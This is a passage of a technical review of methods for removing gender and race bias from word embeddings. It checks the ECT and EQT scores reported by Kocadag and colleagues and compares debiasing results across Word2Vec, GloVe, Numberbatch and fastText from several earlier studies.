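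Debiasing a summed identity by this method is therefore the same as debiasing two ordinary words. The sum also contains nothing that the two words lack, so a stereotype about Black women that does not come from one about Black people or one about women would be missing from the vector before debiasing.

The warmth and competence directions have 300 dimensions, but the joined vectors have 600, and Kocadag and colleagues do not explain how they applied the directions to them. They could have debiased each half separately, which removes the warmth component of both words. Or they could have repeated the direction to get $[u;u]/\sqrt2$, which removes only the average of the two warmth components from each half. If the gender word had a warmth component of 0.3 and the race word one of −0.3, the average would be zero and the projection would change nothing.

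Kocadag and colleagues also needed pairs of compound identities for their tests. There were too many combinations to choose meaningful opposites by hand, so they shuffled the list and paired the identities at random. They repeated this three times for each embedding and each way of combining words, and averaged the results. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on the gender words alone and on the race words alone.

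### Two different tests called ECT

Dev and Phillips introduced the Embedding Coherence Test, or ECT, in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, as a measure of gender bias. They average the vectors of a set of male words and those of the matching female words, and calculate the cosine of each average with every word in a list of professions. They then rank the professions by their similarity to the male average, rank them again by their similarity to the female average, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of profession $i$, and there are $n$ professions and no ties, the correlation is

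$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A score of 1 means that the professions rank in the same order for men and women. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, Dev and Phillips obtained 0.798 before debiasing and 0.996 after linear projection. Omrani and colleagues also use the test to compare the two groups, as does WEFE, whose guide says that values closer to 1 represent less bias.

Kocadag and colleagues describe a different comparison under the same name. They rank the similarities between compound identities and words for warmth and competence, debias the identities, rank the similarities again, and correlate the two rankings. A score of 1 means that debiasing left every rank unchanged. The test measures neighbourhood coherence, not bias, and unmodified vectors always score 1.

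The toy table from the introduction shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. The group-against-group column below compares the four occupations' ranking by similarity to "man" with their ranking by similarity to "woman". The before-against-after column compares the ranking for "woman" with the original ranking for "woman". Tied words share the average of their ranks.

| Treatment | ECT, "man" against "woman" | ECT, before against after for "woman" |
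|---|---|---|
| None | −0.32 | 1.00 |
| Linear projection | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Projection makes the vectors for "man" and "woman" identical, so their rankings agree perfectly. This requires changing the ranking around "woman", which lowers the score for preserving the original neighbourhoods. For example, "carpenter" moves from third place to a tie for first.

### EQT and nearest neighbours

Dev and Phillips designed the Embedding Quality Test (EQT) to replace crowd workers' judgements of biased analogies. For each gender pair and each profession, a program completes an analogy such as "man is to woman as doctor is to". The answer counts as correct if it is a plural or synonym of the profession, and EQT is the share of correct answers. An unrelated word such as "chair" counts as wrong, just as "nurse" does, so scores are low even for vectors with little bias. Some reasonable answers also fail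 because the synonyms come from WordNet, a lexical database that does not list "psychologist" as a synonym of "psychiatrist".

They treat a higher score as a sign of better, less biased analogies, but it could also mean that relations between words have survived debiasing, which is how Kocadag and colleagues interpret it.

EQT also depends on an embedding's vocabulary. When debiasing brings "man" and "woman" close together, their difference is almost zero, so the analogy search for "doctor" returns that word's nearest neighbour. EQT is then roughly the share of professions whose nearest neighbour is an accepted plural or synonym. The Google News file includes capitalized variants that may be nearer than any accepted answer. Numberbatch may have an advantage because its makers used a graph built partly from WordNet to pull related words together.

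### The scores

All the scores below come from vectors after debiasing. The ECT scores of Kocadag and colleagues are as follows.

| Embedding | Method | Race only | Gender only | Summed | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | Subtraction | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.9980 | 0.9989 |
| Word2Vec | Linear projection | 0.936 | 0.958 | 0.9981 | 0.9989 |
| Word2Vec | Partial projection | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.9993 | 0.9998 |
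| GloVe | Subtraction | 0.973 | 0.951 | 0.9987 | 0.9986 |
| GloVe | Linear projection | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.9986 | 0.9985 |
| GloVe | Partial projection | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 |
| Numberbatch | Subtraction | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.9984 | 0.9982 |
| Numberbatch | Linear projection | 0.901 | 0.865 | 0.9984 | 0.9979 |
| Numberbatch | Partial projection | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.9987 | 0.9982 |

In all three families, the ECT for compound identities is always above 0.997, and partial projection has the highest compound ECT, although it ties with subtraction on Numberbatch's joined vectors. Partial projection also has the highest ECT for gender alone and for race alone in every family.

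The scores for individual groups vary more. After linear projection, ECT for gender is 0.958 in Word2Vec, 0.940 in GloVe and 0.865 in Numberbatch. If the test ranks 40 gender words by similarity to a single attribute word, then by Spearman's formula a score of 0.958 means that a word typically moves about three places, and 0.865 means about six. So if ECT compares rankings before and after debiasing, linear projection changes the neighbourhoods of gender words about twice as much in Numberbatch as in Word2Vec.

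The EQT scores, shown here as percentages, differ more.

| Embedding | Method | Race only | Gender only | Summed | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | Subtraction | 5.69 | 4.26 | 2.91 | 3.35 |
| Word2Vec | Linear projection | 5.86 | 4.46 | 2.85 | 3.22 |
| Word2Vec | Partial projection | 4.28 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| GloVe | Subtraction | 19.93 | 23.01 | 12.17 | 12.22 |
| GloVe | Linear projection | 18.75 | 22.90 | 11.84 | 12.65 |
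| GloVe | Partial projection | 18.18 | 25.13 | 8.39 | 9.03 |
| Numberbatch | Subtraction | 13.06 | 10.59 | 11.69 | 11.27 |
| Numberbatch | Linear projection | 13.26 | 10.59 | 14.31 | 13.80 |
| Numberbatch | Partial projection | 12.59 | 10.66 | 12.68 | 12.35 |

Averaged over the three methods and both ways of combining words, compound EQT is 2.7 per cent in Word2Vec, 11.1 per cent in GloVe and 12.7 per cent in Numberbatch. Compound EQT is roughly half of single-category EQT in Word2Vec and GloVe, but in Numberbatch it falls between the scores for gender (10.6 per cent) and race (13.0 per cent).

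The ranking of the methods also differs between embeddings. On compound identities, partial projection is clearly the worst of the three in Word2Vec and GloVe, but in Numberbatch subtraction is the worst and linear projection the best. On single categories, partial projection has the lowest EQT for race and gender in Word2Vec and for race in GloVe. It has the highest EQT for gender in GloVe, by 2.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation there is about 4.7 points, so three runs are too few to establish that lead. In Numberbatch, partial projection is slightly below the other two methods on race, and all three are within 0.1 points on gender.

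Word2Vec's low EQT may not be an effect of debiasing, since an embedding whose nearest neighbours are seldom listed as synonyms would score low even before debiasing. Numberbatch's link to WordNet cannot fully explain the gap, because GloVe has no such link and still scores higher than Numberbatch on single categories.

### What would untreated vectors score?

The ECT of 0.998 for compound identities is the main evidence that debiasing leaves neighbourhoods intact. Under Kocadag and colleagues' definition, unchanged vectors would score exactly 1. The score therefore shows that debiasing changed little, either because it was precise or because it hardly did anything. Only a bias score for the same vectors could show which, and Kocadag and colleagues report none. Of the three methods, only linear projection is certain to remove the component it targets.

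Some details suggest that they may actually have calculated the group-against-group version. ECT as they describe it doesn't use pairs of identities, yet they paired the identities at random and report scores that vary from run to run. A before-against-after test with fixed word lists and a fixed direction should give the same score every time, unless something else varied, such as the extra training on Wikipedia text.

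The scores fit this second reading well. Suppose the test averages the first members of all the random pairs, averages the second members, and compares the two resulting rankings. Chance then decides which identities go into each average, and two random halves of a long list have nearly the same average. The gap between the correlation and 1 is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the list, so going from 40 words to 1,600 combinations should make it about 40 times smaller.

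After linear projection, the single-category scores fall short of 1 by 0.042 to 0.135. Dividing these shortfalls by 40 gives 0.001 to 0.003, which predicts compound scores between about 0.997 and 0.999. The reported compound scores range from 0.9979 to 0.9989. This rough calculation does not prove which test produced the scores, but it shows that the number of combinations could make them this high without any contribution from debiasing.

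On this reading too, untreated compound identities would score close to 1. Random halves of the list do not represent two social groups, so their agreement would not measure stereotyping. Under either version of the test, an ECT of 0.998 in all three families would be expected from vectors that had not been debiased.

The low single-category scores in Numberbatch also have two possible explanations, depending on what ECT compares. If it compares the embeddings before and after debiasing, the gender words in Numberbatch probably have larger components along warmth or competence than in the other two embeddings, so removing those components changes more. If it compares two random halves, the cause could be that the vectors are centred. In embeddings with a strong common component, any two averages share that component and so rank other words similarly. Numberbatch's developers subtracted the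 mean vector in at least one early release, which would remove much of this similarity.

Kocadag and colleagues also state that the differences are statistically significant in every configuration and run, with p-values below 0.05, but they do not specify which differences they tested. If these are the p-values that software usually returns with a Spearman correlation, they come from a test of whether the correlation is zero, not whether debiasing had an effect.

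### The comparison with single-category debiasing

Kocadag and colleagues compare their results with those of Omrani and colleagues and write that the patterns match. They warn that a direct comparison may not be valid because the two studies debias different words, which is why they ran gender and race separately. The larger obstacle to comparison is the test, because Omrani and colleagues report an ECT of 0.83 for gender in untreated vectors, whereas a test comparing vectors before and after debiasing would have given 1.

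Omrani and colleagues trained their own Word2Vec vectors on Wikipedia articles and debiased them 30 times, each time with eight randomly chosen word pairs. They compared the warmth and competence pairs with pairs made for the category under test, such as man–woman for gender. In an appendix, they repeated part of the test on the Google News vectors. All scores below are group-against-group, so a higher score means less bias.

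| Vectors | Treatment | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | None | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Wikipedia | Linear projection, category pairs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia | Linear projection, warmth and competence | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia | Partial projection, category pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Wikipedia | Partial projection, warmth and competence | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
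| Google News | Partial projection, category pairs | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Google News | Partial projection, warmth and competence | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

For Google News, the race column gives the score for Black people. The scores for Asian and Hispanic people are 0.95 and 0.91 with either set of pairs.

On the Wikipedia vectors, partial projection along warmth and competence does almost as well as partial projection with pairs made for the category. On Google News it does better for Black people and for age, but its scores there are much lower than on the Wikipedia vectors. The gender score of 0.85 on Google News is barely above the score of the untreated Wikipedia vectors. Both sets come from Word2Vec, so the method did not give the same result even within one type of embedding. Omrani and colleagues conclude that their approach "generalizes to other embeddings". But they give no scores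 for the untreated Google News vectors, so we can't tell how much bias their method removed there.

### Why partial projection scores so high

Partial projection keeps some of the bias component that linear projection removes. Omrani and colleagues found that linear projection scored far lower on the group-against-group ECT, at 0.82 against 0.99 for gender. It should have scored at least as high if removing bias were what raised the score. Dev and Phillips found no such gap in their GloVe vectors, where linear projection scored 0.996 and the three versions of partial projection scored between 0.994 and 0.997.

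The average vector $\mu$ in the formula for partial projection could explain the difference. A program that follows the formula literally adds this whole vector to every word, which makes all the vectors more alike. In the toy table, the average of "man" and "woman" is (0, 2, 0). Adding it to every word without removing any of the gender component raises the ECT between "man" and "woman" from −0.32 to 0.60.

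Omrani and colleagues found almost no effect from linear projection, although it raised ECT from 0.798 to 0.996 for Dev and Phillips. Omrani and colleagues may have subtracted the mean from the word-pair differences before the principal component analysis, which would leave a direction with little connection to gender.

Kocadag and colleagues give the same formula for partial projection, with $\mu$ as the average of the word vectors that define the subspace. Partial projection may therefore rank first on ECT in Word2Vec, GloVe and Numberbatch because of the added average, which would have a similar effect in any embedding. If ECT is read as comparing ranks before and after debiasing, the explanation is even simpler, because a method that removes less of each word changes fewer ranks. Either way, the one ranking of methods that repeats in all three families could result from the formula.

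### Do analogies survive?

Kocadag and colleagues write that EQT "decreases modestly" after debiasing, but they report no EQT from before debiasing, so their compound score of about 0.11 in GloVe could be higher or lower than the untreated score. In earlier studies, EQT rose in some cases and fell in others. Linear projection raised it from 0.128 to 0.283 in Dev and Phillips's GloVe vectors. In Omrani and colleagues' Wikipedia vectors, partial projection along warmth and competence lowered it from 0.075 to 0.049 for gender and raised it from 0.042 to 0.056 for race.

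Omrani and colleagues caution against drawing much from small differences in EQT, because the accepted answers depend on the available synonym lists. They also ran standard analogy and word similarity tests unrelated to social groups, and these do include a score from before debiasing.

| Test | Untreated | Partial projection, gender pairs | Partial projection, warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
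| Google analogies | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| MSR analogies | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| WS353 similarity | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| RG-65 similarity | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

In one Word2Vec embedding, accuracy on both analogy tests fell by about a quarter after partial projection along warmth and competence. Dev and Phillips measured a smaller loss in a GloVe embedding after partial projection along gender, from 0.623 to about 0.57 on the Google analogies. These are the most direct measurements of whether analogies survive. Kocadag and colleagues did not run such a test on their three embedding families, so we can't tell from their results whether Numberbatch loses more or less accuracy than the others.

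Their advice on choosing a method also conflicts with their own scores. They write that linear projection and subtraction remove more bias "at a higher cost to analogy behavior", and they present partial projection as the cautious choice. Yet partial projection has by far the lowest compound EQT in Word2Vec and GloVe. For users who care most about analogies, they recommend Numberbatch with linear projection or subtraction, but subtraction has the lowest compound EQT of the three methods there.

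### Errors in the averages

Summed identities, whose vectors are added, and joined identities have almost the same mean EQT score. Kocadag and colleagues report means of 0.1031 for summed identities and 0.0889 for joined ones, but the nine scores for summed identities in their own tables average 0.0874. This puts joined identities ahead by a negligible 0.0015. In their breakdown by embedding, joined identities score higher in Word2Vec and GloVe, and summed identities score higher in Numberbatch.

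They also write that GloVe has higher ECT scores than the other embeddings when they debias a single category. This is true of the average for race, where GloVe scores 0.969 and Word2Vec 0.960. For gender, Word2Vec's average is slightly higher, at 0.960 against 0.957. When the two are compared separately for each method and category, GloVe scores higher in three of the six comparisons.

### A control for the choice of direction

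Even scores for untreated vectors would not show whether the results had anything to do with warmth and competence, because removing a random direction from a 300-dimensional embedding also leaves most neighbourhoods intact. If two words have a cosine of 0.5 and each has a typical component of 0.046 along the random direction, removing that direction would change their cosine by only 0.001 to 0.003. A control that removes random directions would show how much of a high ECT comes from removing any direction at all.

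*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier compound-identity study, used such a control on a different type of model. El Kacemi and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which human rights articles applicants to the European Court of Human Rights had invoked. During training, they added a penalty meant to weaken associations with warmth and competence, using 38 pairs of opposites. The penalty did not reduce differences in predictions between demographic groups, and it made explanations of the predictions less faithful, meaning that the model was less able to reproduce a prediction from only the words ranked as most important. When they shuffled the word pairs so that the pairs no longer represented warmth or competence, the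 explanations became less faithful in the same way. They conclude that the effect came from adding a penalty of this form, whatever words it used. Because they tested a contextual model with a different method, their result does not show that warmth and competence are irrelevant in Word2Vec, GloVe or Numberbatch.

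## Do tests on other embeddings show the same pattern?

Tests on other embeddings show a similar pattern. Debiasing usually lowers a bias score in every embedding, but the size of the reduction varies, and the best method for one embedding is often not the best for another. Sometimes the same method weakens a stereotype in one embedding and strengthens or reverses it in another.

Schlender and Spanakis debiased Numberbatch alongside Word2Vec and GloVe, as did Kocadag and colleagues, but most researchers choose fastText as their third embedding. FastText learns by prediction, like Word2Vec, but it contains no Word2Vec or GloVe vectors, so it is a more independent third case than Numberbatch.

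### Removing gender components one by one

Kresin and colleagues rescaled the vectors of GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText to length 1 and applied principal component analysis to the differences between paired words such as "he" and "she". They then removed the components $u_1, u_2, \dots$ both one at a time and cumulatively, where $k=3$ means removing the first three together. After each removal they measured direct bias, WEAT, the average distance words moved, and the share of each word's nearest neighbours that stayed the same.

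When Kresin and colleagues removed the first component, direct bias fell to nearly zero in all three embeddings. Removing any other single component had almost no effect on direct bias. They conclude that the concentration of direct bias in the first component is "a general property of static word embeddings".

If they measured direct bias along $u_1$, both results follow from the definitions. The first is the zero that any linear projection gives. The second follows because the components are perpendicular to each other, so removing $u_2$ leaves the component along $u_1$ unchanged:

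$$\big(v-(v\cdot u_2)u_2\big)\cdot u_1=v\cdot u_1$$

Vectors of random numbers would give the same two results. Kresin and colleagues do not state how they chose the direction for direct bias. If they estimated it separately, for example as he − she, the results would support a more modest finding, that two estimates of the gender direction nearly coincide.

The distance that words move also has to grow. After the first $k$ components are gone, a word has moved by

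$$\|v-v'\|=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v\cdot u_i)^2}$$

Each further component adds a term that cannot be negative, so the steady increase in all three embeddings is another algebraic fact.

The measured share of variance in the first component depends on the word list. The difference vectors from $n$ word pairs have at most $n$ components, so a short list makes any embedding's variance look more concentrated. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, used 42 gender pairs and found that the first component explained less than 40 per cent of the variance in five of their six embeddings. They put the figure from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who used ten pairs, at around 60 per cent. Kresin and colleagues report about 48 per cent for the first component and nearly 80 per cent for the first five,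 but don't name the embedding.

WEAT responded differently in each embedding. As Kresin and colleagues removed more components, the score sometimes fell and sometimes rose again. To see why, let $\bar x$, $\bar y$, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the average vectors of the two target sets and the two attribute sets. For vectors of length 1, the difference between the target sets' average associations is

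$$(\bar x-\bar y)\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)=\sum_i \big[(\bar x-\bar y)\cdot u_i\big]\big[(\bar a-\bar b)\cdot u_i\big]$$

where the sum runs over a full set of perpendicular directions. Removing a direction deletes its term, apart from small changes caused by the new vector lengths. Some terms can be negative. If the terms are 0.06, −0.03 and 0.02, the score starts at 0.05, falls to −0.01 without the first, rises to 0.02 without the first two, and reaches zero without all three. The terms differ between embeddings, so agreement on WEAT would be real evidence that a result generalizes, and Kresin and colleagues did not find it.

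The share of unchanged neighbours declined overall in all three embeddings as more of each vector was removed. This decline is expected but not mathematically guaranteed, because a word can regain a lost neighbour. The plots compare rescaled curves, so they do not show which embedding lost the most neighbours.

### When a stereotype reverses or grows

Debiasing can push a WEAT score past zero because it deletes a large positive term from the sum above and leaves the negative ones. Karve and colleagues found this overshoot with hard debiasing in both GloVe and Word2Vec. They used male and female first names to represent gender, and compared hard debiasing with conceptors. The table gives the range of their effect sizes across different lists of gendered words.

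| Test | Embedding | Before | Hard debiasing | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career–family | GloVe | 1.78 | 1.20 to 1.24 | −0.51 to 0.78 |
| Career–family | Word2Vec | 1.81 | 1.55 to 1.59 | 0.84 to 1.45 |
| Career–family | fastText | 1.67 | 1.14 to 1.47 | 0.24 to 0.95 |
| Math–arts | GloVe | 1.09 | −0.60 to −0.53 | −0.52 to 1.04 |
| Math–arts | Word2Vec | 1.00 | −1.17 to −1.07 | −0.49 to 1.10 |
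| Math–arts | fastText | 1.19 | 0.15 to 0.21 | −0.50 to 0.73 |
| Science–arts | GloVe | 1.34 | −0.51 to −0.45 | −0.20 to 0.93 |
| Science–arts | Word2Vec | 1.16 | −0.55 to −0.46 | 0.09 to 0.69 |
| Science–arts | fastText | 1.48 | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.36 |

In Word2Vec, hard debiasing changed the math–arts effect from 1.00 to about −1.1, so female names became more associated with mathematics than male names were. Because the test is one-sided, the p-values of 0.99 or 1.00 reflect this reversal rather than an absence of bias, and the result would be significant if tested in the other direction. Hard debiasing also reversed the science–arts association in Word2Vec and both associations in GloVe. It reversed nothing in fastText, and it only weakened the career–family association in all three embeddings.

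An effect size of −1.1 does not mean that the new association is as strong as the old one, because effect sizes do not measure strength. Karve and colleagues do not report the WEAT test statistic, which would show whether the two are equally strong.

Conceptors lowered most of the scores, but they too overshot in some cases, and with pronouns alone they slightly raised the math–arts effect in Word2Vec. The method that leaves the smaller effect varies by test and embedding. On career and family, conceptors did better with every word list in every embedding. On math and arts, they did better with three of the four shared lists in GloVe and Word2Vec, but hard debiasing did better with all four in fastText. Conceptors left the smaller effect in 21 of the 36 comparisons.

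To test for racial bias, Karve and colleagues compared European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Conceptor debiasing reduced the effect from 1.35 to 0.69 in GloVe and changed it from 0.41 to −0.27 in fastText. In Word2Vec, the effect moved further from zero, from −0.27 to −0.55, although neither value is significant.

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, found that their own method strengthened a gender stereotype in GloVe while weakening it elsewhere. The method replaces lists of gendered words with dictionary definitions, which they assume to be mostly free of bias. They represent each definition by a weighted average of the vectors of its words. A small neural network then learns a new vector for each word under three requirements:

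1. A second network can reconstruct the original vector from the new one.
2. A third network can reconstruct the definition from it.
3. It is close to perpendicular to whatever part of the original vector the definition does not account for.

| WEAT test | Word2Vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math–arts | 0.85 → 0.53 | 0.43 → 0.82 | 1.14 → 0.86 |
| Science–arts | 1.18 → 0.96 | 1.21 → 1.44 | 1.16 → 0.88 |
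| European American and African American names | 0.46 → 0.16 | 1.33 → 1.04 | 0.79 → 0.46 |

The increases do not occur with all GloVe vectors. When Kaneko and Bollegala repeated the gender tests on a different file of GloVe vectors, their method lowered both effects, from 0.49 to 0.35 and from 1.22 to 1.05. Hard debiasing again pushed both effects below zero on that file, to −0.40 and −0.11, which supports what Karve and colleagues found.

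Kaneko and Bollegala also tested the vectors in a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. They compared its accuracy on sentences that match occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. On sentences that require knowledge of the world, the gap after debiasing fell from 19.9 to 17.4 points with GloVe and from 20.2 to 18.9 with Word2Vec, but did not fall with fastText. GloVe therefore improved the most in this test, even though its gender WEAT scores had risen.

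Dictionary definitions can also contain stereotypes. Kaneko and Bollegala found that some occupations still leaned strongly female after debiasing, and noted that the dictionary they used defines one sense of "nurse" as "a woman who is the custodian of children".

### Hard and soft debiasing under four measures

Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023) found no large reversals from hard debiasing in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*. They tested both hard and soft debiasing on Word2Vec, fastText and GloVe. Soft debiasing shrinks the gender component of neutral words while trying to preserve all the dot products between words. No association that started out positive went below −0.21.

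The choice of words probably explains the difference from Karve and colleagues' results. Fersini and colleagues represented gender by pronouns and similar terms. Hard debiasing equalizes many of these terms, so their WEAT gap is zero by construction. First names are outside the equalized pairs and can keep differences that the method did not target.

The table averages the WEAT and group-against-group ECT scores over all the word sets that Fersini and colleagues used, ignoring the sign for WEAT. The last three rows for each embedding come from SemBias, a set of multiple-choice analogies. Each question offers a pair that differs in gender by definition (gentleman–lady), a stereotyped pair (doctor–nurse) and two unrelated pairs (such as cat–dog). A program picks the pair whose difference is most similar to he − she.

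| Embedding | Measure | Original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | WEAT, average size | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Word2Vec | ECT, average | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Word2Vec | SemBias, gender by definition | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| Word2Vec | SemBias, stereotyped | 13.4% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Word2Vec | SemBias, unrelated | 3.9% | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| fastText | WEAT, average size | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
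| fastText | ECT, average | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| fastText | SemBias, gender by definition | 91.1% | 77.7% | 82.0% |
| fastText | SemBias, stereotyped | 6.5% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| fastText | SemBias, unrelated | 2.3% | 17.5% | 11.9% |
| GloVe | WEAT, average size | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GloVe | ECT, average | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| GloVe | SemBias, gender by definition | 83.5% | 77.0% | 80.9% |
| GloVe | SemBias, stereotyped | 11.5% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
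| GloVe | SemBias, unrelated | 5.0% | 15.2% | 11.1% |

Hard debiasing reduced the average size of the WEAT effects by 79 per cent in Word2Vec, 77 per cent in fastText and 80 per cent in GloVe. This is the closest agreement on size in any of these studies, but much of the agreement comes from the equalizing step. Soft debiasing, which has no such step, gave more varied reductions of 69, 61 and 76 per cent respectively.

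On SemBias, the program chose fewer stereotyped pairs after either hard or soft debiasing in Word2Vec, fastText and GloVe, but it also chose fewer correct pairs and more unrelated ones. Soft debiasing reduced stereotyped choices more than hard debiasing did in all three embeddings. Hard debiasing reduced correct choices more than soft debiasing did in Word2Vec, but less in fastText and GloVe.

RNSB gave the least consistent results. For career and family words, hard debiasing raised the score from 0.0059 to 0.0065 in Word2Vec and from 0.0026 to 0.0031 in fastText, but lowered it from 0.0075 to 0.0036 in GloVe. These scores are tiny, and Fersini and colleagues do not report how much they vary between training runs of the classifier, so the two increases could be noise.

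Fersini and colleagues conclude that results agree across embeddings but differ between measures. Their averages support this for WEAT and ECT, but results for RNSB and the loss of correct analogies also differ across embeddings.

### Does the best method stay the best?

Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing of Distributional Word Vector Spaces*, tested three methods on embeddings that all came from Wikipedia: fastText, GloVe and the continuous-bag-of-words version of Word2Vec. Their methods were:

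- **Projection:** They take the difference between every word in one set and every word in the other, find the top singular vector of all these differences, and remove it from each word.
- **Alignment:** They find a rotation or reflection that moves one set of words as close as possible to the other, apply it to the whole embedding, and average the result with the original vectors.
- **Neural network:** They train a network to make words from both sets equally distant from a list of attribute words, with a penalty for moving vectors too far.

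In the toy table from the introduction, alignment and projection can give the same result. Flipping the sign of the first number moves "man" exactly onto "woman" and "king" onto "queen". Averaging each flipped vector with its original sets the first number to zero, as projection does. In a real embedding, no reflection or rotation matches the two sets exactly, so the methods can give very different results.

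The table shows WEAT effect sizes for two tests. One compares science and art words with male and female words, and the other compares flower and insect words with positive and negative words.

| Test | Embedding | Before | Projection | Alignment | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science–art | fastText | 1.30 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Science–art | Word2Vec | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
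| Science–art | GloVe | 1.28 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Flowers–insects | fastText | 1.67 | 0.08 | 1.57 | 0.18 |
| Flowers–insects | Word2Vec | 1.13 | −0.07 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Flowers–insects | GloVe | 1.38 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

On the gender test, alignment almost eliminated the effect in fastText, leaving 0.10, and was the best method in Word2Vec, but it was the weakest in GloVe, leaving 1.08. Small differences on this test mean little because it uses only eight science and eight art words, and even the effect of 0.81 in Word2Vec before debiasing is not significant. The gap between fastText and GloVe is much harder to attribute to noise. On the flowers and insects test, projection left the smallest effect in all three embeddings, so whether the methods rank the same way across embeddings can depend on the word lists.

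WEAT and ECT also gave conflicting results for alignment. Alignment cut the WEAT gender effect in fastText from 1.30 to 0.10, but group-against-group ECT fell from 0.735 to 0.718, which indicates a little more bias.

Lauscher and colleagues tested whether clustering could still separate science words from art words after debiasing. Projection ranked first in every embedding, lowering clustering accuracy from 91–100 per cent to 57–63 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. The other two methods left accuracy at 95 per cent or more. But the direction that projection removed was estimated from science and art words, not from "he" and "she". The low accuracy therefore shows that this direction also separates science and art words that were not used to estimate it, and is less direct evidence about gender.

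They also combined the methods and concluded that no single one handles every aspect of bias. Even a combination may not work on every embedding. Alignment with projection left gender effects of 0.00 in Word2Vec and 0.18 in fastText, but 0.98 in GloVe.

### Agreement with human similarity ratings

Whether debiasing makes an embedding more or less useful also differs between families. WordSim-353 lists 353 word pairs with people's ratings of how related the words are. Researchers correlate these ratings with the cosines between the words' vectors. The table shows the correlation, multiplied by 100, before and after four debiasing methods.

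| Method | Word2Vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary-based (Kaneko and Bollegala) | 62.4 → 60.3 | 60.6 → 68.9 | 64.4 → 67.0 |
| Conceptor (Karve and colleagues) | 69.3 → 69.3 | 73.8 → 75.2 | 78.8 → 77.4 |
| Projection (Lauscher and colleagues) | 59.4 → 59.8 | 60.5 → 59.6 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Neural network (Lauscher and colleagues) | 59.4 → 52.2 | 60.5 → 58.6 | 73.8 → 65.1 |

Only the changes within a row are comparable, because the researchers used different files and different kinds of correlation. The dictionary-based method lowered agreement with the ratings in Word2Vec and raised it in GloVe and fastText. The 2.1-point drop in Word2Vec is small, and its scores on four other similarity tests rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points. In GloVe, scores on all five tests rose by 5.6 to 9.0 points. Kaneko and Bollegala list a sixth test, for rare words, but its scores are identical to another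 test's, probably because of a copying error.

They attribute the improvements to information from the dictionary, but that does not explain why GloVe gains so much more than Word2Vec from the same dictionary. Conceptors use no dictionary, yet they also helped GloVe most. Over the seven similarity tests that Karve and colleagues ran, the average change was +2.0 points in GloVe, +0.9 in Word2Vec and −0.4 in fastText. Both methods may help GloVe more because they weaken a component shared by most GloVe vectors. Mu and Viswanath found that this kind of change improved similarity scores.

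Analogy results followed the same order in Kaneko and Bollegala's tests. After debiasing, accuracy on the Google analogy questions rose from 76.8 to 77.3 per cent in GloVe, but fell from 74.0 to 73.7 in Word2Vec and from 87.1 to 85.7 in fastText.

### Removing six kinds of bias in turn

Dwyer and colleagues tested a wider range of embeddings. Three were static: GloVe, Word2Vec and the vectors supplied with spaCy, a language-processing library. For the other three, they fed single words to the contextual models BERT, SBERT and GPT-2. They kept only the 58,264 words that all six shared, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the comparison. They then applied hard debiasing for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background, one after another.

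They checked the results with 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to ...", and judged whether each answer was biased, wrong or both.

| Embedding | Biased answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17 → 33 | 33 → 66 |
| Word2Vec | 19 → 30 | 22 → 51 |
| spaCy | 24 → 37 | 26 → 53 |
| SBERT | 4 → 29 | 4 → 35 |
| BERT | 16 → 41 | 53 → 87 |
| GPT-2 | 5 → 27 | 88 → 90 |

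Both numbers rose in every embedding. Across all the embeddings, the number of biased answers rose after debiasing for five of the six characteristics, including from 28 to 78 for disability and from 19 to 54 for socioeconomic background. For gender, it fell from 15 to 14.

Much of the increase probably comes from the equalizing step. After hard debiasing, "rich" and "poor" differ only along the bias direction, and neutral words have no component along it. Suppose poor − rich has a component of −0.8 along that direction. For "rich is to invest as poor is to", a neutral word that has a dot product of 0.5 with "invest" scores 0.5. A word that the method has placed on the "poor" side, with a component of −0.4, gains 0.32, so it outscores the neutral word even if its dot product with "invest" is only 0.2.

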